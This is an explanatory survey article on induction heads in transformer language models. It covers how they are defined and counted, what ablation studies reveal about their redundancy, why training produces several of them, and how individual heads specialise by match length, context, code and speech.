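# Why language models have so many induction heads and how they specialise

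## What induction heads are, how they are counted, and the question Nanda asked

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that continues a pattern that has already appeared once in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in 2021 in two-layer models. Larger models contain many of them. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about two dozen by one recent count. The job looks simple enough for a single head. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Anthropic work, published a list of open problems that included why models have so many induction heads and how the heads specialise.

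### The two-step circuit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Each position also has a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Each head reads from the residual streams of earlier positions and adds the result to the residual stream of the current one.

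Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that each head splits into two parts that researchers can study separately. Write x(j) for the residual stream at position j, and a(i, j) for the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The head's output at position i is then

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · W_O W_V · x(j), summed over all positions j up to i.

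The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets the shares a(i, j) by comparing the residual stream at i with the residual stream at j. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value"), the matrix product W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

Now take a text of the form A B ... A, where the model should predict B. One head on its own cannot manage this. Its attention depends only on what the two positions hold, and at the start the position of B holds nothing about the token before it. So the work takes two heads in different layers:

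1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head working at B attends one position back. It writes into B's residual stream a mark that amounts to "A came before me".
2. In a later layer, the induction head working at the second A compares A with the marks at all earlier positions. It finds the match at B, attends there, and its OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit.

Where the head attends does not depend on which token B is, and how it copies B does not depend on which token A is, so the circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. If A has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

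Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights of a two-layer model without MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately). If the account is right, the matrix that compares tokens and the matrix that copies them should both map tokens to themselves, which would give them mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored at the extreme positive end for both matrices. The question of why models have so many induction heads already arises in small models like this one, where a single previous-token head often served several induction heads in the next layer.

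### Two definitions under one name

The circuit gives a mechanistic definition of an induction head as a head that works in these two steps. Confirming it means reading the algorithm out of the weights, which is much harder in a large model with MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore switched to a behavioural definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They show the model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that should come next if the repetition continues (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

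Olsson and colleagues wanted a definition that fits any model because they were making a large claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the gap in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, the gap grew from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single head had information about which token preceded each position, the gap grew in one-layer models too. The evidence is strong for small models without MLP layers, but the researchers acknowledged that it was mostly correlational for the largest models, which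 had up to 13 billion parameters.

A head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head without meeting the mechanistic one. GPT-2 seems to contain induction heads that behave the same way but use a different circuit, with no previous-token head. In this circuit, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

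The simple circuit explains only part of what induction heads do, even in two-layer models, which are about the simplest that can have them. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, tested the circuit in a comment published alongside the 2022 paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution survived. Perfect previous-token attention preserved 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, preserved about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens added 10 points, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained.

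Nobody has traced the circuit for every high-scoring head in a large model, so any claim that such a model has "many induction heads" relies on the behavioural definition.

### The induction score

The usual measure turns the prefix-matching half of that definition into a number. Take N random tokens and show them to the model twice, so that the first copy fills positions 1 to N and the second fills N + 1 to 2N. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the induction score of a head as

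I = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1.

With five tokens the layout looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | E | A | B | C | D | E |
| Position the head should attend to | | | | | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | not scored |

At the second B, position 7, the formula uses the attention to position 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, which holds C. An induction head should attend there because C followed B the first time. The sum has four terms, one for each position from 6 to 9, so it is divided by N − 1. A head that put 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention on the right positions would score 0.8. A head that always attends to the previous token, or to the earlier copy of the current token, would score zero.

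Random tokens make the test strict by removing the word associations that could lead a head to the right word in ordinary prose. The score doesn't measure copying, which Olsson and colleagues measured separately by checking how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to compared with the other tokens in the sequence. Many later counts use only the attention score.

### How many is many?

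Scores vary continuously, so the number of heads counted as induction heads depends largely on the chosen cut-off. Olsson and colleagues saw a clear group of heads scoring far above chance, but the separation was sharper in their small models than in their large ones.

A recent example comes from Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, who counted induction heads in four models after further training on specific tasks. They showed each model 50 random tokens twice and ranked its heads by score. Their rule combines three numbers. The first is the elbow, the rank at which the falling curve of scores bends most sharply, which they looked for among the top 20% of heads. The other two are the number of heads scoring above 0.1 and the number scoring above 0.3. The count is

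K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3).

They cut at the elbow, but never keep a head that scores below 0.1 or drop one that scores above 0.3. Suppose a model has 30 heads above 0.1, 12 above 0.3, and an elbow at rank 20. The rule gives 20 induction heads, but a researcher could also correctly report 30 by using 0.1 alone, or 12 by using 0.3 alone.

A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.014 on this test. A head at 0.1 scores about seven times that, but still puts nine tenths of its attention elsewhere.

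Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six datasets, which gives six counts per model:

| Model | Attention heads in total | Induction heads counted | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 24–26 | 17–18% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 336 | 33–40 | 10–12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 57–64 | 11–12.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 15–61 | 1.5–6% |

Larger models do not always have more induction heads. Llama-2-7B has twice as many attention heads as Llama-3.2-1B but no more induction heads. The top 20% of GPT-2 Small's heads is only 28, so its count is close to the highest value the elbow could give and needs some care.

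The low count of 15 for Llama-2-7B comes from the version trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The version trained on CoQA, another such dataset, has 61. Training on SQuAD may have weakened many heads, or the elbow may have moved along a smooth curve. The count fits either explanation, but under the counting rule, at most 15 heads in the SQuAD version can have scored above 0.3.

Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* (2022) avoids the cut-off by showing every head in a heat map. It has one map for each of about 40 open models, from toy models that Nanda trained for interpretability work to larger ones. Each cell is one head, with layers running across and the heads of a layer running down, and its colour shows the head's average attention to the token after the previous copy of the current one. Readers can compare whole models at a glance and see where in each network the bright cells lie,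 but counting the induction heads still requires choosing a cut-off.

The depth of induction heads also varies between models. In the 24-layer and 40-layer Anthropic models, most sit in the first half of the network. Tom Lieberum applied the same behavioural test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. Head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL was a clear example. When the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book was repeated, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

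### What a high score leaves open

A head can pass the test on random tokens but mostly do something else. Olsson and colleagues gave examples from their 13-billion-parameter model. One head scored 0.85 on prefix matching. When the same text appeared in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier version that would be translated next. Another head scored 0.94. When lines followed simple templates, such as a month and then an animal, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template, even where the words differed.

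*Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023), an essay by an interpretability researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, offers an explanation. Heads that normally use grammar, meaning and topic may fall back on plain copying in random sequences, where nothing else helps with prediction. The essay's evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, where four heads rank in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying: 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Earlier research had worked out what these heads do in sentences such as "Mary and John met for lunch, and John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Heads 9.6 and 9.9 copy the right name into the answer, while 5.5 and 6.9 help to detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass that on to other heads. The scores put all four in the same class, although they do different jobs in this sentence.

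The test can also miss heads. In the comments under the essay, its author reports finding heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores. It was unclear what those heads do.

The count of induction heads may be high partly because of the test, which gives that label to heads with various main jobs if they all do the same thing on random input.

### The problem as Nanda posed it

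Nanda's problem appears under the heading "Things that confuse me in models". It begins "Models have a lot of induction heads. Why?" Nanda then invites the reader to work out how the heads specialise and why a model "needs so many". The problem's number, 2.27, comes from a category-based numbering scheme that Jay Bailey's *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* introduced.

Nanda graded the problem B–C and gave it a star. The grades are explained in the introduction to the list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). A B problem is within a beginner's reach but will probably take at least several weeks. A C problem is harder or vaguer, and could fill an internship of two or three months. A range means the problem has an easier and a harder version, or a lot of room to go deeper. Nanda starred the problems that seemed exciting, and described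 this choice as entirely subjective. In a note added in July 2024, Nanda called the list fairly out of date and no longer recommended it as a guide to what is worth working on.

The problem contains two questions, and answering one may not answer the other. The first is why training produces so many induction heads, and what a model gains from a twentieth that it did not get from the first nineteen. The second is how the heads differ in function. They could be near-copies of one another, with no specialisation to explain, or each could have its own job, which would also explain their number. The word "needs" may be too strong, since removing a few induction heads may change a model's predictions very little.

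There is good evidence that at least some induction heads differ. In GPT-2 Small, they vary in how many preceding tokens must match before they respond. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B where the current token has occurred several times, each time with a different successor. The induction heads selected among those successors in different ways, depending on the context. The standard score cannot detect this difference, because almost every token in a random sequence shown twice has only one successor.

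## What removing induction heads shows, and why training produces several

Researchers test whether a model needs its induction heads by ablation, which means running the model with some heads' outputs set to zero or held at their average and measuring how much worse it performs. When it performs almost as well, they often call the heads redundant, but that word can cover three different situations.

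The model may have backup heads, which do little until the main heads are removed and then take over. GPT-2 Small has backup heads for the sentence about Mary and John. They copy the right name into the answer mainly when researchers remove the heads that normally do so. Self-repair is the broader term for later parts of a network compensating for a missing part.

The heads may instead all work at once and together contribute more than an accurate prediction requires. Suppose eight heads each raise the logit of the right token by 1.5 relative to the only alternative, for a total lead of 12. The model then gives the right token a probability above 99.99%. With three heads removed, the lead is 7.5 and the probability is still 99.9%. With six removed it is 95%, and with all eight removed it is 50%. Although each head contributes the same amount to the lead, the probability drops substantially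 only after most of them are removed.

Or the experimenter may have removed too few heads. If twenty heads share the copying, a model that has lost five of them still has fifteen. In that case the model may have no spare heads.

To identify spare heads, a researcher has to check whether the remaining heads change their output after the removal. Most of the experiments below measured only the model's loss or accuracy, so the three situations are hard to tell apart.

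### How much copying do five heads carry?

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed the five heads with the highest induction scores from each of six models. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. Wang defines the induction gain as

G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the repeat.

No model can predict random tokens the first time, so the gain, meaning the drop in loss when the same block repeats, measures copying from the context. For the intact GPT-2 Small, the loss is 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the repeat, a gain of 12.40. Holding the outputs of the top five heads at their averages raised the loss on the repeat to 7.65 and removed 60.8% of the gain. On ordinary text, the same removal raised the loss by only 0.09 nats.

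Wang also removed a larger set of heads, chosen from the weights alone. For every pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated how closely the directions the earlier head writes to match the directions the later head reads from. A clustering algorithm then sorted most of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five top induction heads and a previous-token head, 4.11. Removing this community destroyed 94.7% of the gain. Removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9%.

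The 30 heads may not all do the copying. Removing 4.11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 heads other than 4.11 and the top five induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing those 25 heads together destroyed 72.9%, even though the top five were still in place. Several heads may be able to supply the information about previous tokens, so the induction heads lose their input only when all of those heads are gone. The redundancy would then lie partly in the earlier step of the circuit. Some of the 24 may also be weaker induction heads, since recent counts for GPT-2 Small run to about two dozen. Wang links the result to backup heads and self-repair, but did not measure whether any head changed its output after a removal.

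The effect of removing five heads varies widely between models. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each removal destroyed. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Heads in total | Top five heads removed | Community removed (its size) | Same number of random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
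| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |

We can learn little about induction heads from Wang's sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, because removing random heads also destroyed most of its gain. The community result for GPT-2 Large is also hard to interpret. A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the repeat worse than the first block, and the same removal raised its loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the removal did much more than stop the copying.

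Wang attributes the low figures for GPT-2 Medium and Large to compensation by other heads. But five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, 1.3% in Medium and 0.7% in Large, so the experiment removed a smaller part of the copying mechanism in the larger models. Size can't fully explain the results either, because removing five heads from Pythia-2.8B, only 0.5% of its total, eliminated 41.3% of the gain. Some models seem to concentrate copying in a few heads much more than others do.

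The percentages also make the damage to the larger GPT-2 models look smaller than it was. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the top five heads raised the loss on the repeat from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the right token (its geometric mean) fell from about 82% to 54%. In GPT-2 Large it fell from about 79% to 55%. The induction gain fell by less than 5% in both models because it is measured from a loss of more than 12 nats. Both models still copied fairly well without these heads.

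### Tests in which a few heads matter more

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used a harder test. Each of 2,000 sequences contains a random pair A B once, surrounded by filler, and ends with A. The model should predict B. Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, did so in only 74 sequences (3.7%).

Xu first removed six heads, and accuracy fell only to 2.1%. Most of the six turned out to have other functions. Xu then screened all the heads by selectivity, meaning how much more attention a head gives to B than it would if it spread its attention evenly.

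| Heads removed from Pythia-410M | Accuracy | Right answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 74 |
| 3 heads from an earlier, incomplete search | 0.85% | 17 |
| All 8 with selectivity of at least 100 | 0.10% | 2 |
| All 11 with selectivity of at least 50 | 0% | 0 |

Xu concludes that Pythia-410M spreads induction over more heads than earlier searches had found. The model lost the ability completely only when all 11 heads were removed, but three of them accounted for 57 of the 74 right answers, so the evidence for the other eight comes from the remaining 17 sequences. Head 11.14 attends mainly to the first token of the text, but removing it alone halved the accuracy.

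In models with about a billion parameters, removing even fewer heads eliminated most of the accuracy, though accuracy was again very low to begin with. Removing three heads from Pythia-1B cut its accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and removing two from OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cut it from 1.00% to 0.05%. In Pythia-1B, removing 11 random heads from the same layers as the induction heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%, depending on which heads were removed. Since removing heads can raise its accuracy from 4% to 36%, Pythia-1B has more ability to copy than its normal score suggests, so this test measures more than the strength of the induction heads.

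Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, also found that removing a few heads can have a large effect. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new input, for example by whether a four-letter string follows a repeating pattern, as XHXH does. Of the model's 1,024 heads, removing the one with the highest prefix-matching score did little. Removing the top three or more cut recall on the strings with a pattern by about 75 to 77 percentage points. In two similar tasks with pairs of words, the drop was 53 to 63 points.

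This task requires the model to choose a label based on examples, which is a broader skill than copying. In the letter tasks, removing three heads also improved recall on strings without a pattern, so part of the collapse may come from the model choosing the label for those strings more often. As Doan and colleagues removed more heads, some outputs broke down altogether.

The results are easier to reconcile if many heads contribute and some tasks need less than their combined effect. When a block of 128 tokens repeats, the match between the two copies soon becomes long, and the larger GPT-2 models can lose several heads with little effect. In Xu's test only one token matches and the models can barely answer, so removing fewer heads is enough to lower their accuracy. Another model of GPT-2 Small's size got 16.1% right on Xu's test, and removing any one of three induction heads lowered that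 by 5 to 10 percentage points. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it by giving the same model both tasks and removing the same heads.

Some evidence suggests that one head can also compensate for another. A January 2026 data-attribution study, which traced heads to the training data that shaped them, found that some induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model strengthened as others weakened, but it did not find this in a 14-million-parameter model.

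### Why training builds several

Removing heads from a finished model cannot explain why training produced them, so Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training as well as after it. They used small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model must give the matching label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to look them up in the context rather than memorise them.

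The trained network got 99.99% right. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads, attending more to the correct label than to the wrong one. The strongest, Head 3, also emerged first. Singh and colleagues then compared two kinds of removal:

- With only Head 3 left in the second layer, the network still got about 98% right. Other heads did worse alone, such as 75% for Head 2.
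- With only Head 3 removed, the network also got about 98% right. Removing any other single head made almost no difference.

The researchers also switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the loss fell with each addition, whether or not Head 3 was included. The weaker heads therefore contribute even when Head 3 is working, a clear case of heads adding to a total that is already sufficient. Someone who removed only one head at a time would have wrongly concluded that seven of the eight did nothing.

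To test whether the network needed several heads to learn, the researchers trained it again with only one second-layer head active from the start. They did this for each of the eight heads, and all eight versions learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for the final result.

However, faster learning does not fully explain why there are eight heads. A network trained with only Head 3 and one other head had a learning curve close to that of the full network, so most of the gain in speed seems to come from the second head.

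The circuit's wiring suggests why additional induction heads form easily. The first layer had three previous-token heads, connected many-to-many with the induction heads. One previous-token head could support three of the strongest induction heads on its own, and induction Head 3 could use any of the three previous-token heads. An induction head that starts to form later can therefore use previous-token heads that already exist.

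Singh and colleagues' account of the learning process makes this more precise. They found that an induction circuit needs three parts to develop together: the previous-token step, the matching and the copying. In a simplified version with one number for each part, the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²,

and the rate at which training increases a is (1 − abc) · bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already at 1, it is 0.9, some 90 times faster. Each part learns slowly while the others are missing, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. When the researchers supplied a perfect previous-token step from the start of training, the sudden improvement took a little over a third as long as before.

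The first induction head would then be the hardest to form, because later ones would start with part of their circuit already in place. Singh and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits their observation that Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network, even though it was the third slowest to learn when it was the only head. The standard training objective also does not penalise duplicate heads, so as long as some error remains, training can strengthen any head that helps reduce it.

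Later heads may instead form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 on its own failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, but the other heads generally did worse on those sequences than on the rest, which suggests that the sequences were hard. When the researchers gave each head perfect attention, so that only copying errors remained, Head 3 made more of its errors on two of the five labels. Heads 1 and 5, which emerged later, made almost none on those two. They may have specialised in what Head 3 copied badly, but Singh and colleagues considered the evidence too weak to decide.

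Their main findings held across five random starting points, but all the networks were very small and trained on a task that a single head can solve. A language model's loss never gets close to zero, so some error always remains that another head might reduce.

### A model with a separate copying output

Larger language models have since provided a test of what happens when they have another way to copy. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with an extra output that points to an earlier position in the text and predicts the token found there. The model's prediction for a token v is a mixture:

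p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocabulary(v) + λ · p_copy(v).

Here p_vocabulary is the usual prediction over the whole vocabulary, and p_copy is the total attention that the copying output gives to earlier positions holding v. The model sets λ, the weight on copying, separately at each position.

On a repeated block of random tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying output had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while ordinary models trained in the same way had 13 to 15. The models with fewer induction heads also copied better. When the text was 2,048 tokens long, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second half, worse than the 10.8 nats from giving every token equal probability. The matching model with the copying output predicted the second half almost perfectly.

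Godey and Artzi trace the advantage to a bottleneck in the normal output layer. Their smallest model has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens but a residual stream only 576 numbers wide. During training, the error signal for all those tokens has to pass back through the residual stream, and more than 99% of it (measured by gradient size) is lost. The copying output chooses among the positions in the text, which are far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary, and up to 85% of its signal gets through at early positions. The rest of the network therefore gets a better training signal for copying.

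Two further experiments with models of about 100 million parameters support this account. When the researchers blocked the training signal from the copying output to the rest of the network, only about a quarter of the improvement in loss remained. They also trained models on single bytes. This vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the width of the residual stream, which removes the bottleneck, and the copying output brought no improvement.

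But Godey and Artzi did not report how many induction heads the models in these two experiments had. The experiments help to explain why the copying output lowers the loss, but not why the number of heads falls. The better training signal may let the network build a few sharp heads instead of many weak ones. Or the copying output may reduce the error so much that little is left for additional heads to reduce, as Singh and colleagues' results would suggest. Counting the heads in the byte-level models would help, because if ordinary byte-level models also have many induction heads, the bottleneck cannot be the main reason for them.

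The comparison of 4 with 13 to 15 also has limits. The count leaves out the copying output, which works much like an extra, very strong induction head at the end of the network. Some heads may also have dropped just below the cut-off of 0.3 without disappearing. If induction heads only copied tokens into the prediction, it would be hard to explain why four remain, since the copying output does that better. They may pass information to heads in later layers, as some of GPT-2 Small's induction heads do in the sentence about Mary and John.

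## How heads that copy tokens divide the work

Induction heads can overlap enough to compensate for one another and still differ in when they respond. Some of the evidence for these differences comes only from attention patterns, which show where a head attends but not whether the model uses what the head copies. Studies that changed the input or removed heads provide stronger evidence. The most thoroughly tested difference is prefix length, the number of consecutive tokens that must match the earlier passage before a head responds.

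### How long a match a head needs

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which Nanda co-supervised, examines why models have so many induction heads. It uses sparse autoencoders to compare heads 5.1 and 5.5, two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, often responds to something a person can name, such as "the next token is 'board', because 'board' followed this token earlier".

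The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer, on the outputs of the layer's 12 heads placed end to end. Each feature is then a long vector with one slice for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head k's share of feature i is

share(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σ ‖d(i, j)‖, summed over all heads j in the layer,

where d(i, k) is the slice for head k. For each head, they inspected the ten features with the highest shares. Head 5.1 had features that responded when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier passage.

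They then tested this idea without autoencoders, using random tokens with matches of a chosen length. Head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token, and its score rose less as the match grew.

If a text contains A B C and later ends in A B, heads 5.1 and 5.5 both attend to C. If a random token X replaces the second A, the text ends in X B. Head 5.5 still attends to C, because C followed B the first time, but 5.1's attention to C almost disappears, because a one-token match is too short for it. When Kissane and colleagues made this change in real text, 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

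A model could gain from having both kinds of head. If a story contains "Uncle Bob laughed" and "Mayor Bob frowned", a match on "Bob" alone points to both verbs, while a match on "Uncle Bob" points only to "laughed". But long matches are rarer, so a head that needs one will often have nothing to copy.

The standard induction score hides this difference because it is measured on repeated blocks, where every match after the first is at least two tokens long, and 5.1 responds to those matches. Heads like 5.1 could also sustain copying in a repeated block but would add little in Xu's one-token test. This may help explain why removing a few heads did more damage in that test. The study comparing 5.1 and 5.5 also found signs of both kinds of head in GPT-2 Medium.

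Changing the input changed where the heads attended, so the evidence for this split is partly causal. There is also some evidence that the heads affect predictions differently, since head 5.1's direct contribution to the logit of the right token rose sharply once the match was long, while 5.5's stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of ordinary text, when 5.1 attended strongly to a token, that token usually came after a long match, whereas for 5.5 it usually came after a one-token match. These tests did not include removing either head to check which predictions got worse.

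*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of a smaller model, found long matching but no clear division of work between the heads. The model has two layers, no MLP layers and two induction heads. The method feeds the real text into some routes through the network and an unrelated text into all the others. If the model's loss on each token stays the same, the chosen routes are enough to explain its behaviour. An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% if it reproduces the loss on every token.

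The simple two-step circuit scored 28.2%. Adding routes through which other first-layer heads carry information about the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the induction heads match up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%, and three was the shortest window that worked well. One first-layer head attends to several recent tokens and could supply the information needed for the longer match.

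Kissane and colleagues read this result as showing that both heads match long prefixes, unlike in GPT-2 Small, where they found that heads divide the work. But the experiment widened the window for both heads at once, so one may have relied on the wider window much more than the other. A model with two induction heads also has less room to specialise than one with about two dozen.

### Which earlier occurrence a head attends to

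Saanum and Schulz recorded the attention of five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B to see how heads select among several earlier occurrences of a token. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so differences between them must come from their weights.

The researchers first showed the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Head 1 attended mostly to the most recent earlier copy, head 6 to the first one, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also spread its attention over all the copies, but included tokens around the successor. Match length cannot easily explain these differences, because every copy is identical.

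When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the order of the tokens in the third copy, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. The scrambled copy contained the same tokens, but they no longer predicted what came next.

A harder test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C. Each version appeared three times, in a mixed order such as A B A C B C A B C. A token could have a different successor in each version, so a head that matched only the current token would spread its attention over all of them. Most of the heads instead attended mainly to successors from the same version as the current token. Head 7 attended to all versions alike during the first three blocks and mainly to the same version after that.

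Saanum and Schulz interpret the change in head 7 as learning within the text, perhaps driven by prediction errors. Some of the change may have a simpler cause, since the first, second and fourth blocks in the order above have no earlier copy of their own version and the head therefore has no correct place to attend to. Heads that need a long match would also pass both scrambling tests, so this kind of selectivity may overlap with the difference between 5.1 and 5.5. The preference for the first or latest copy looks like a separate difference.

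All of this evidence comes from attention patterns. A follow-up paper, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), added causal tests. The researchers arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders and showed the resulting chunks in random sequence. For example, c is followed by a in the chunk "b c a" but by b in the chunk "c b a". In a harder version, the chunks also came in repeating groups.

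In all three Qwen2.5 models tested, some induction heads in later layers learned which successor to attend to, but those in earlier layers did not. The results also held in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B.

They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary language. One text links San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, mentions the Alamo again, and ends with "how much I liked San". Head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 2.3 attended about equally to both. Matching a longer run of tokens cannot distinguish the two cities, because "liked" did not come before "San" in either earlier mention. Head 19.3 seems to depend on the second mention of the Alamo, which would make it similar to the heads that match by meaning.

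In their first causal test, Saanum and colleagues set the output of every induction head to zero. On the chunk sequences, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The models therefore needed their induction heads for this task, but the test cannot separate the contributions of selective and unselective heads because it removed both together.

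The second test removed head 13.4, which attends to the previous token and sits one layer before induction head 14.3. Without it, 14.3 still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context. This suggests that 13.4 supplies more than the identity of the previous token, because losing only that should have impaired 14.3's ability to find successors. Other previous-token heads may have supplied the basic match.

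An induction head can therefore be selective because of what earlier heads have written into the residual stream. That would also explain why the selective heads appear in later layers, where more of this information is available. But the five heads in layer 15 received the same information and still behaved differently, so this is not the whole explanation.

### Code, ordinary text and speech

Induction heads may also specialise in copying different kinds of material. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies another two-layer model without MLP layers, whose two induction heads are 1.6 and 1.7.

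The coefficient in the title measures how much precision a head's weights need. The researchers randomly nudge those weights around their trained values, keep the rest of the model fixed, and record the average rise in loss. A large rise means the model's predictions depend on a lot of information in those weights. Measuring the loss on only one kind of text shows how much of that information matters for predicting that kind.

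The two heads ended with nearly identical values on the general training data, but head 1.6 had a clearly higher value on code. Code contains many exact repeats, such as variable names and standard syntax, so an induction head could well specialise in it. The absolute values are uncertain for a transformer, but the researchers consider the ranking of heads more reliable.

They checked this by replacing each head's output with its average and finding the tokens whose loss rose most. For head 1.6, these tokens were more often part of repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters. This is causal evidence that the heads differ, but the examples come from the tokens where each head matters most. They show that head 1.6 leans towards code, though it also handles other repeats.

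Head 1.7 formed several thousand steps before head 1.6 in a training run of 50,000 steps. Removing each head from saved versions of the model confirmed this order by showing when the remaining head began to improve predictions late in the text. Head 1.6 may have developed to handle repeats that 1.7 copied badly, a possibility Singh and colleagues raised for their own small network. The timing is consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it.

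A larger contrast is between written and spoken input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on mixed text and speech. SpiritLM receives speech as tokens that each stand for 25 milliseconds of sound. The researchers gave it examples of written sentences with their spoken versions and asked it to speak a new sentence.

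Each head received one induction score for the speech tokens in these prompts and another for the text tokens. The 50 highest-scoring heads for speech and the 50 for text had 25 heads in common.

The researchers then set groups of heads to zero. Removing all 50 top heads for either kind of token greatly reduced performance. Removing only the 25 speech-specific heads reduced it about as much, while removing the 25 text-specific heads reduced it less. Removing 50 random heads had only a small effect.

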